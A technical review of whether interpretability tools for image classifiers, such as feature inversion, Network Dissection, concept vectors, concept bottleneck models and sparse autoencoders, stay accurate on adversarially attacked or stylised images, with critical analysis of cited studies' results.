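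Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a limit on what visualisation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and wants to predict its activation on a new image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. For any rule that predicts from the visualisations, and for any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme images on which the rule's worst error is at least that large. This holds even if the unit is known to belong to a neural network. Intuitively, a function's highest and lowest points don't determine its values elsewhere.

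This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for arbitrary networks, but trained networks may be much better behaved than the counterexamples. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues themselves recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

### What newer decoders add

Recent inversion methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Some also feed the generated image back into the classifier, a check missing from the mountain lion example. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, did this with a diffusion model trained to generate images from the last activation map before pooling. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how well each classifier recognised images that the same diffusion model generated from a class name instead of activations.

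| Classifier | Cosine similarity to the original activations | Same top class as the original | Recognised when generated from the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

On clean photographs, the ResNet50 decoder's cosine of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. In Mikriukov and colleagues' experiments, the strongest attacks lowered the cosine in the last layers of a ResNet50 to about 0.2, or 78 degrees. The two studies compute the cosine differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the decoder's own error on a ResNet50 is not much smaller than the change caused by the attacks. The error is smaller for the two newer classifiers.

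The match in the predicted class is also weak evidence on its own, because for the ResNet50, images generated from the class name did slightly better on this measure than images generated from 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations. The activations do supply other information, such as the layout. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the activations over positions before generating images, the cosine for the ResNet50 fell to 0.09 and the match in the top class fell to 22%.

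A small test used artworks, whose style differs from that of ImageNet photographs. The images reconstructed from ConvNeXt's activations kept the content well, but strayed further from the original style than reconstructions of photographs did. The part of the decoder that reads the activations was trained only on ImageNet and may never have learned how ConvNeXt represents brushstrokes, so this result doesn't show that ConvNeXt discards artistic style.

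Any inversion method can fail to recover details that the representation contains. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) states that reconstructions reflect what a representation omits if the inverting network is powerful enough. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* treats recoverability as relative to the decoder and tests how much more larger decoders recover. It also trains the decoder on shuffled targets as a control, to measure how much it can fit when there is nothing to learn. For stylised images, one would also have to train the decoder on them.

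In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) generated images from the representations of networks trained without labels. They then ranked 50,000 validation images, including the original, by how close they were to each generated image. The original's average rank was 1.00 for one network and 1.01 for another, so it was almost always the nearest. But rank doesn't measure distance, and the nearest of 50,000 images can still be some distance from the generated one.

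Bordes and colleagues also tested small adversarial perturbations. Judging mainly by the generated pictures, these affected the representations of networks trained with labels more than those of networks trained without them. The networks trained without labels also seemed to keep more detail about the background and the object's style. If they do, stylisation should change their representations more visibly, even though they seem harder to attack.

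Re-encoding the reconstructed image becomes more important when researchers edit the activations. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes rotations of a vision encoder's features that systematically shift the colours of the reconstructed image. Researchers would have to feed the recoloured image back into the encoder to find out whether it represents those colours in the same way. When Neukirch and colleagues mixed the activations of two photographs, the cosine similarity between the mixed activations and those of the re-encoded picture was usually lowest for an equal mix. They take this as a sign that the average of two activation maps is not in general well defined, and they call for a way to detect activations outside the decoder's range.

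Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, in *Linking in Style*, build a check of this kind into their search for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's answer. They alter the penultimate layer's activations step by step, generate a picture from them, and stop when the classifier assigns the new class to the generated picture, or after 2,000 steps without success. An edit that changes the class scores but not the classifier's answer for the generated picture would fail. However, they fitted the link between activations and pictures only on generated images that the classifier had classified correctly, not on misclassified ones.

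If the reconstruction of an attacked photograph has a low cosine after re-encoding, it could be because no natural image has the attacked representation or because the decoder missed one that does. Running the same decoder on clean photographs of the new class helps to distinguish these explanations. If the decoder reproduces the representations of real mountain lions well but that of the attacked Siamese cat badly, the attacked representation is probably unlike that of any real mountain lion.

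## Do unit labels and concept vectors keep their meaning on changed images?

Unit labels and concept vectors avoid the main weakness of reconstructions because they do not use a decoder, which could fill in plausible details. But both depend on parts that researchers fitted to clean images, so a unit's threshold can be wrong for an altered image. An altered image can also activate a unit labelled "bird" when it contains no bird.

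### A fixed threshold

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of the positions in clean photographs. It labels the unit only if the regions above the threshold have an overlap score above 0.04 with some concept.

Suppose a unit's activations on clean images follow a normal distribution. The threshold then lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. If an alteration raises the unit's activation by one standard deviation everywhere, the unit exceeds the old threshold at

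$$1 - \Phi(2.576 - 1) \approx 5.8\%$$

of the positions, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 11.5 times as many as before. A concept that covers less than 0.23% of the positions can't score above 0.04 with regions this large, even if they contain all of it. A fall of one standard deviation does similar damage. The unit then exceeds the threshold at only 0.017% of the positions, and no concept that covers more than 0.44% can reach the required score. In both cases the unit still ranks the positions in the same order as before.

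The size of this effect depends on how the activations are distributed. With an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the same rise would increase the share from 0.5% to only 1.4%. Recomputing the threshold on the altered images removes the problem. If the unit then regains its label, only the threshold was miscalibrated; otherwise, the unit probably now responds to something else.

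### Units that follow the prediction

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examined what units respond to in attacked images. They attacked each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs towards the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability, producing 500,000 attacked images. To make each perturbation work on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, they minimised the distance from the original image plus the sum of the three networks' losses for the target class.

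For each unit, one study collected the 1% of clean photographs and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most. One unit in VGG-16's last pooling layer responded to birds' heads in clean photographs. Among the attacked images, its highest activations came from pictures of various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It did not respond to attacked images that really showed birds.

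To test this across all convolutional layers, they recorded how often each class appeared among a unit's top images. Let $p$ be this distribution for the clean photographs and $q$ the distribution for the attacked images. They compared the two with a cosine similarity that gives some credit for related classes,

$$\frac{p^{\top} C q}{\sqrt{p^{\top} C p}\,\sqrt{q^{\top} C q}}, \qquad C_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2},$$

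where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Classes two steps apart count as 0.14 alike, and classes four steps apart as almost entirely different. They computed the similarity twice, with $q$ counting either what the attacked images show or the classes that the attacks aimed at. The more a unit specialised in a few related classes, the lower the similarity in content and the higher the similarity in target class.

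The fall in content similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. If no unit responded to the content of attacked images, every unit's top attacked images would show a random mix of classes. That mix would resemble the top clean images of an unselective unit, which are also mixed, but not those of a unit that prefers birds. The unselective units may therefore have lost just as much of their response to content as the selective ones. The rise in target similarity is more convincing, because a random mix of target classes would have lowered it too.

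Dong and colleagues conclude that these units respond to patches that help to predict a class, rather than detecting objects or parts. On attacked images, the label "bird head" fails the check on meaning. It may still pass the check on effect, since an attack can hardly raise the score for "bird" without activating the units that feed into it. One could also say the unit represents the network's evidence for a bird, which on clean photographs nearly always comes from a bird's head.

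The same paper compares the attacked representations with ordinary variation between photographs, a comparison missing from Mikriukov and colleagues' cosine similarities. In the last convolutional layer, attacked images were on average 1.07 (AlexNet), 1.26 (VGG-16) and 1.34 (ResNet-18) times as far from clean photographs of their own class as those photographs were from one another. Their distance to the target class was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76 of the usual distance between the two classes. The attacks therefore move the representation out of its own class and some way towards the target class. We can't tell whether it reaches the target class without the distances among photographs of that class.

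### How many units keep a label?

In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured how many units lose their labels. They begin with a score that needs no labels. For a unit $n$ and a concept $c$, they define

$$\mathrm{consis}(n, c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n),$$

collect these probabilities for all classes in a vector $p$, and compute $p^{\top} A\, p$, where $A$ measures the similarity between classes in the same way as $C$ above. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, and one that responds equally to $N$ unrelated classes scores $1/N$.

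In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the average score was 0.0261 over all images, which is what a unit would score if it responded equally to 38 unrelated classes. Over attacked images the average was 0.0133, equivalent to 75 classes. The average also fell from 0.0296 to 0.0187 in VGG-16 and from 0.0162 to 0.0116 in AlexNet. The score measures only how concentrated a unit's responses are, so a unit that switched completely from birds to balls would keep the same score.

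They also applied Network Dissection to clean and attacked versions of its annotated photographs. The table gives the percentage of units aligned with each type of concept. "Adv" marks networks they trained on both clean and attacked images.

| Network | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Parts, clean | Parts, attacked | Textures, clean | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
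| AlexNet-Adv | 16.4% | 11.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16-Adv | 30.9% | 17.4% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18-Adv | 33.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

If these are the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, the number of object units fell from 177 to 33 in VGG-16 and from 173 to 31 in ResNet-18. More object units than this may have lost their original label, because a unit whose label changed from "dog" to "car" still counts as an object unit. The number of texture units in VGG-16 fell by 76%, nearly as much as the number of object units (82%), even though adversarial perturbations don't visibly change an image's textures.

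Part of the fall could come from the threshold. Dong and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed it on the attacked images, and they give no figures for random noise of the same size. They also don't separate the images where the attack changed the prediction from those where it didn't. Comparing the two groups would help show whether the labels fail because of the perturbation or because the prediction changed.

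Their training method minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(x^*, y) + \beta\, d\big(h(x), h(x^*)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $x^*$ is an FGSM copy of $x$. The last term keeps the two representations close together. It worked quite well for VGG-16, which kept 56% of its object units under attack instead of 18%. ResNet-18 kept 70% of its texture units instead of 34%, but only 20% of its object units instead of 18%.

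This poor result for objects is surprising, because the same training raised ResNet-18's consistency score on attacked images from 0.0133 to 0.0206. But the consistency test used FGSM, the same attack as in training, while the Network Dissection test used an iterative attack towards the least likely class, which is probably stronger. Retraining lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean photographs from 66.3% to 54.0%, and even against FGSM it raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 27.6%. Since the network still misclassifies most attacked images, its object units can't be expected to stay unchanged.

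### Finding the concepts again after an attack

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has annotated. Mikriukov and colleagues searched for concepts without using annotations, by applying NMF separately to the activations of clean images and of their attacked copies. They illustrate the method in a late layer of ResNet18, using images of fire trucks attacked with "taxi" as the target class.

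NMF approximates the activations $A$ by a product $WM$, in which each row of $M$ is a concept. Multiplying an image's activations by $M$ gives each concept a map of where it is active. Mikriukov and colleagues enlarged these maps to the size of the image and measured how much each clean concept's map overlapped with each attacked concept's map. They then paired the concepts to maximise the total overlap, and counted a concept as changed if its pair's overlap fell below a chosen limit (75%, 50% or 25%).

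In the fire truck example, a windscreen concept appeared before and after both the BIM and the C&W attack, though it highlighted different areas. BIM also produced a concept that the researchers could not interpret and that had no good counterpart in the clean images. A concept for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance under both attacks, and its weight went from −7.61 to −24.97 under BIM and to −27.45 under C&W. After the C&W attack, every concept still had a counterpart, but the correlation with the clean images was 0.6 for concept ranks and 0.76 for concept weights.

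These correlations are hard to interpret because there were apparently only five concepts, judging by the numbering, and 21 of the 120 possible orderings of five items have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with any given order. NMF also does not fix the scale of a concept, since making a concept ten times larger and its entries in $W$ ten times smaller gives the same product. Weights from two factorisations are therefore comparable only if both scale their concepts the same way.

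A larger problem is that the method mixes two kinds of change. The attack changes the network's activations, but refitting NMF can also produce different concepts even when the network's behaviour is unchanged, because the result depends on the images and the starting point. With a fixed number of concepts, a strong new pattern can also displace an old one. The old windscreen pattern might remain in the activations but no longer be among the five that describe them best.

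Mikriukov and colleagues don't describe a control in which NMF is run twice on clean images, with different photographs or starting points, to show how much the concepts change without an attack. Their comparison between attacks partly makes up for this. C&W changed fewer concepts than BIM and PGD in every network, while instability in the fitting alone should have affected all three attacks' results about equally. So at least the extra changes under BIM and PGD probably come from the attacks.

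Instead of refitting, one can keep the clean concepts $M$ and compute their maps for the attacked image. If the old windscreen map still covers the windscreen, the network still responds to the windscreen, regardless of what a new factorisation finds. This method doesn't reveal new concepts, so it complements the comparison of separate fits. The maps in this layer have only 7 × 7 positions, each about 32 pixels wide, so neither method can detect small shifts.

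### Concept vectors and probes from clean images

A concept vector $v$ fitted on clean images provides two numbers for a new image: the position of its representation along the vector, $h(x) \cdot v$, and the slope of a class score along it, $\nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$. An attack changes the position by $\Delta h \cdot v$. Whether it changes the slope depends on the layer. In a ResNet, the class scores are a linear function of the penultimate layer, $g_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, so

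$$\nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v = w_k \cdot v$$

for every image, whether clean, attacked or stylised. If someone reports that a concept's influence on a class is stable in this layer, the result is true by construction and provides no evidence of robustness.

In earlier layers, the slope depends on which later units are active, and Sabour and colleagues found that attacks change this a great deal. The slope could therefore change even if the concept's activation did not.

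A linear probe measures a representation's position along a direction. Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues tracked these measurements during an attack in *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a forum post they describe as preliminary. They used about 2,600 training and 336 test photographs of fruit and vegetables in 36 classes. Two annotators labelled colours, shapes and backgrounds. The researchers then fitted one probe per concept and layer to CLIP's vision encoder and ran an iterative version of FGSM against a classifier built on the encoder.

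Poupart and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks change the outputs of concept probes only in the later layers. As an attack changed the prediction for a lemon to "tomato", the output of the "ovaloid" probe in layer 11 fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose. The "sphere" output did not change in layers 0 and 6. In an attack from lemon to banana, the output of the "yellow" probe stayed the same in all three layers.

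The shape results are consistent with perturbations growing with depth. However, the "sphere" probe also worked less well in early layers on clean images, so it might have missed a change there. The result for "yellow" shows little about colour, because lemons and bananas are both yellow and the attack didn't need to change that. Probes for "yellow" and "red" during the attack from lemon to tomato would have been a better test.

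It is also unclear whether the probes detect shapes. Nearly all tomatoes in such a dataset are round, so a probe can identify "sphere" by recognising tomatoes and other round fruit. An increase in its output might then only reflect the classifier's new prediction of "tomato". Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that some of their concepts may stand for classes, such as "pulp", which is mostly equivalent to "orange or lemon". Testing the probe on sliced tomatoes, which are not spherical, would help show whether it detects the shape or the fruit.

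Read-out networks that Islam and colleagues fitted on clean photographs lost most of their ability to name objects on stylised images, which suggests that concept vectors for objects may fail in the same way. A vector for a texture such as "striped" needs a different test, because stylisation can add or remove stripes. One could redraw the same car in a striped style and in a blotchy style. If the vector still means "striped", the striped car's representation should lie further along it than the blotchy car's. An adversarial perturbation towards "zebra", by contrast, may move the car's representation along the vector without adding visible stripes.

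### Attacks on the tool's own example images

An attacker can also leave the explained image alone and alter the examples that define the concept. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked concept vectors in this way. For each example image $x_i$ of a concept, they used PGD to find the perturbation

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| h(x_i + \delta) - \mu \big\|,$$

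with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 20 steps. In an untargeted attack, $\mu$ is the average representation of unrelated images. In a targeted attack, it is the average representation of another concept's examples.

A simple kind of concept vector shows why this works. Let $v = \mu_C - \mu_N$ be the difference between the average representations of the concept's examples and of random images. If the attack moves every example a share $s$ of the way towards $\mu_{C'}$, the average for another concept, the vector becomes

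$$v' = (1 - s)(\mu_C - \mu_N) + s\,(\mu_{C'} - \mu_N).$$

At $s = 1$ this equals the vector for the other concept, although it still has the old name. Brown and Kvinge trained a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages, but their attack had the same effect.

They tested the attack on InceptionV1 with sets of 40 example images, and refitted each vector against 70 different sets of 50 random photographs. They scored a concept by its average slope over the images the network assigns to a class. The untargeted attack made "scaly" look much less important for several classes of snake, though for green snakes one layer hardly changed. The targeted attack made corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures appear important for recognising honeycombs. Perturbations made for InceptionV1 also worked on MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, where stripes no longer seemed to matter for zebras.

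Refitting the vector against many sets of random images, which Kim and colleagues recommend as a safeguard, does not protect against the targeted attack. The altered examples share a real direction in the layer, so the result stays consistent across refits. Repeating the analysis with new example images from another source would be a better safeguard.

Brown and Kvinge used the same altered images against a form of feature visualisation that adds a concept vector to the search, to steer the picture of what a unit detects towards a chosen concept. They measured how far the pictures changed with a variant of the Fréchet inception distance. Pictures from two runs with different clean examples of "striped" were 0.26 apart. Pictures from the attack were 1.39 and 1.34 away from those of the two clean runs, but adding Gaussian noise to the examples produced distances of 1.21 and 1.14. The pictures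 from the attack and from the noise were 0.36 apart, little more than the distance between the two clean runs.

For this tool, then, most of the damage does not depend on the attack's chosen direction. Brown and Kvinge also found that noise disturbed the concept scores, and they suspect that natural differences between the example images and the network's training data could do the same. This could affect anyone who uses close-ups of textures from one dataset to explain photographs from another.

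These attacks do not change the network's activations or answers on the zebra photographs, so any change in the explanation is an error of the tool. When someone attacks the zebra photograph itself, the network may stop using stripes, so a changed score may be correct. Results from the first kind of attack therefore don't show whether concept vectors remain accurate on attacked images.

### Models that predict through named concepts

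A concept bottleneck model makes the named concepts part of the network. Its first part predicts a score for each concept from the image, such as "curved beak", and its second part, often a single linear layer, predicts the class from these scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = W \hat c + b.$$

Such a model passes the check on effect by construction, since the image can influence the class only through the concepts, but it can still fail the check on meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image, so a score for "wing colour" may depend on something other than the wing. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) also questions the belief that models interpretable by design are more robust. It attacks a different kind of model, which compares images with stored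 prototypes, and discusses how concept bottlenecks defend against such attacks.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct wrong concept scores, after which the model predicts the class again. This could be useful against adversarial perturbations, because the attacked photograph still looks normal and a person can easily see whether a bird's beak is curved. If the person corrects every score, the attack no longer affects the predicted class. On a stylised photograph, a person can still correct the shape concepts, but the right value for "red wings" may be unclear.

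Many newer models have less of this protection because the annotated concepts are often not enough to identify the class, so designers let other information about the image bypass them. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows how this harms models under distribution shift. On photographs of 200 bird species annotated with 112 concepts, keeping only a quarter of the concepts lowered the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model from 71.0% to 56.5%. The accuracy of a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector with room for additional information, fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%.

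They then added salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces some pixel values with extreme ones, and corrected the concepts. Once every concept was corrected, the plain model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction sets a score to a fixed value. The CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images. The corrections did not remove the additional information its vectors contained from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning".

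Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the additional information when the model is unsure about a concept. It represents the concept by

$$c_i = \bar c_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x),$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the same for all images, $r_i(x)$ depends on the image, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability. At a probability of 0.5 the entropy is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.99 about 92% of it remains. On a set of animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts, corrections on noisy images worked up to about 48% better than with the CEM.

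Without corrections, noise still greatly reduced accuracy. With a quarter of the bird concepts and 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy was 29.7% and the CEM's was 24.1%, compared with about 74.5% for both on clean images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also discuss blurring, lower resolution and changed backgrounds. Adversarial perturbations could be harder for MixCEM to handle, because its protection assumes that the model is less certain about unusual images. PGD can make a classifier almost completely confident in a wrong class. If it can do the same for a wrong concept, MixCEM would keep the image-dependent part.

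Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies attacks on concept bottlenecks directly. He trained a ResNet-18 to predict 312 concepts and, from these, 15 species of bird. For a linear second part, the smallest change in the concept scores that makes a wrong species $t$ overtake the right species $y$ has length

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{(w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t}{\|w_t - w_y\|},$$

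apart from a small margin. His defence, SPECTRA, adds a penalty $-\log(1 + \|\delta\|^2)$ to the training loss so that this length increases. The weight $\lambda_s$ controls the strength of the penalty.

| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Average length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

No row of the table has both the length of over 4,200 and the accuracy loss of at most 2.2% given together in the abstract. At a length of 4,250, accuracy is 10.6 points lower than without the defence.

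The larger lengths can't be true distances to the nearest boundary for correctly classified images. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores are at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. "Auklet" must become more likely than "albatross" somewhere on the straight line from the scores of a correctly classified albatross to those of a correctly classified auklet, so the nearest boundary is at most 17.7 away. The larger lengths may be too long because Sridhar's algorithm also makes all the other species tie just below the target. An attacker doesn't need to do this, and it can make the change much longer than necessary.

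The defence may also give little protection against changes to the pixels. Its penalty uses the annotated concept values, so it acts directly only on the second part of the model, not on the first part, which predicts concepts from the image. Sridhar proves that changing the concept scores by $\|\delta\|$ requires a change of at least $\|\delta\|/L$ in the pixels, where $L$ limits how strongly the first part can amplify a change, but he does not report $L$. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level is a change of length 1.5. For the bound to rule out an attack of that size at $\|\delta\| = 14.3$, $L$ would have to be below about 9.4, and deep networks can amplify changes much more than that.

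Only two examples involve altered pixels. PGD changed the unprotected model's prediction for a black-footed albatross to "least auklet", and random noise changed its prediction for a sooty albatross to "Laysan albatross". SPECTRA classified both altered images correctly. The examples show the models' class probabilities but not their concept scores, so SPECTRA may have predicted the right species from the wrong concepts.

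## Do sparse autoencoder features still describe the network under attack?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a layer's activations. Researchers name these features afterwards by looking at the images that activate them, whereas concept vectors and bottleneck models start from concepts that people have already named. SAEs are usually trained on activations from clean images. An SAE will still return a list of active features for an attacked image, but the list may not describe what the network is doing.

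### How a dictionary can fail

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard loss. With feature activations $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$ and rebuilt activations $\hat h$, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

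The penalty influences which patterns get their own feature. If a pattern of strength $a$ has its own column in the dictionary, the penalty for representing it is $\lambda a$. Building the same vector from 100 perpendicular columns takes an activation of $a/10$ on each, which raises the penalty to $10 \lambda a$. Training therefore tends to give common patterns their own columns. A pattern that appears only under attack never adds to the training loss, so it may not get its own column.

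The SAE's response to such a pattern depends on how large the pattern is. In a layer with 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 49,152 features, a new direction unrelated to the dictionary typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with each feature. If an inactive feature switches on when its input rises by 1, a change of length 5 in the new direction activates no features, because a feature would need a cosine of at least 0.2. A change of length 10 requires a cosine of only 0.1 and activates about 140 features, most of them weakly.

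So the SAE may miss the change completely or spread it over many weak features, none of which represents the new pattern. The numbers are only illustrative, because real features don't point in random directions. In a TopK SAE, the number of active features can't increase, but new features can displace old ones.

### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the overlap between features, and that this may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then rebuilds them:

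$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Each feature that the network learns has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights roughly counts the learned features. Dividing it by 20 gives the features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. (The paper's formula divides by $n$, its symbol for the 100 inputs, but the ratio could then hardly exceed 1.)

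Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often input features were present in the data. When most features are zero most of the time, the network can store more of them, because they seldom interfere. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked each network with a perturbation one tenth as long as the average input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error.

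Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker may have few overlaps to combine. With a different attack, taken from earlier work on toy models, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

This comparison changes the data's sparsity along with the superposition, so sparsity itself could affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, since fewer ReLUs are active. They partly address the objection in their next experiment, which keeps the sparsity the same and changes the training. New networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable.

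The retrained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension can't fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others. Stevinson and colleagues' work on the geometry of class directions supports this.

### More active features in ResNet18

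No one can directly count the features in a trained image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to estimate how much superposition it has. They fitted SAEs to several layers of ResNet18 and counted the active features for clean and attacked images:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
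| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD the count in the last stage is 2.8 times the clean count. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign that an iterative attack exploits interference that builds up through the layers. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in their chart of these ratios.

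The results for FGSM fit this account less well. FGSM raises the count by 29% in the first stage but by less than 2% in the last. Yet in Dong and colleagues' tests, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18, the same architecture, to 4.4%. Gorton and Lewis don't state the size of their attacks, so theirs may have been weaker. Still, an attack probably doesn't need hundreds of extra features to change the prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues' comparison with C&W showed that PGD often continues long after the prediction has changed, and some of the extra features may come from those later steps.

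The layer widths are also unclear. The paper lists the four stages as having 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The width matters because 351 active features is still a fairly sparse description of the attacked image in a layer of 2,048 dimensions, but hardly a sparse one in a layer of 512, where it is more than two thirds of the number of dimensions.

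In a separate test, Gorton and Lewis fitted TopK SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active features to an ordinary ResNet18 and to three adversarially trained ones. At every setting, reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They take this as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, because a layer with more features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct from a few of them.

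They acknowledge that SAE error is only a proxy for superposition, but say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. There are at least two candidates, and one is a representation that varies in fewer dimensions, which a small dictionary can rebuild more easily. This kind of representation doesn't necessarily have less interference. When Stevinson and colleagues used weight decay to reduce the effective number of dimensions, the signs of interference between classes became stronger.

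The other possible explanation is a narrower set of features. Olson and colleagues found that the activations of a ResNet trained only on ImageNet were much easier to reconstruct than those of two more general vision encoders, and they attribute this to the ResNet's features being specific to ImageNet. Adversarial training might narrow a network's features in a similar way. Comparing the SAE with PCA at the same number of components would help to test the first explanation. If PCA error fell just as much in the robust networks, the SAE result would be weak evidence about superposition.

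### Real features or a poor fit?

The jump from 126 to 351 has three possible explanations. The attack may activate many real features through interference, as Gorton and Lewis propose. The SAE may instead be breaking an unfamiliar change into features from its dictionary. An overall increase in activation scale could also push more features past their thresholds.

Interference does not have to increase the count. In the earlier example, small increases in 100 perpendicular features added up to exactly the vector of the target feature at full strength. The sparsest description of this vector is the target feature alone, so a good SAE might activate one new feature instead of 100. The almost unchanged count under FGSM is therefore compatible with interference, and the large count under PGD is not specific evidence for it.

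The reconstruction error on attacked images, which Gorton and Lewis do not report, would help to separate the two explanations. It is best to measure it on the change itself. Let $\Delta h = h(x') - h(x)$ be the real change and $\Delta \hat h = \hat h(x') - \hat h(x)$ the change in the rebuilt activations, and compute

$$\frac{\|\Delta \hat h - \Delta h\|^2}{\|\Delta h\|^2}.$$

The score is 0 if the SAE reproduces the change exactly and 1 if its output does not change at all. This score could be compared with the scores for two other changes to the clean activations. The first is the difference between two clean photographs, which the SAE should reconstruct fairly well, and the second is a random vector of the same length as $\Delta h$, which it should reconstruct badly. If the attack's score is close to that of the clean difference, the SAE's features do make up the change, but if it is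 close to that of the random vector, the 351 features are mostly a product of the poor fit.

Refitting the SAE on a mixture of clean and attacked images is a less decisive test. If the number of active features drops, the old dictionary may have lacked a direction. But the number would also drop if the attack often activates the same 200 real features together, because the sparsity penalty favours merging them into one.

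### Passing attacked activations through an SAE

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether a network behaves the same when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations. The test appears in an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper and remains in the revision for the ICML 2026 conference. Both versions call it preliminary. It uses the 12-layer vision encoder of a CLIP model and publicly available SAEs that expand 768 dimensions to 49,152 features.

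They collected 10,000 photographs that the model classified correctly and that an attack with $\epsilon = 0.02$ made it misclassify. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about five grey levels out of 255. They inserted the SAE at one layer at a time and measured the accuracy:

| Input | Without SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
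| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

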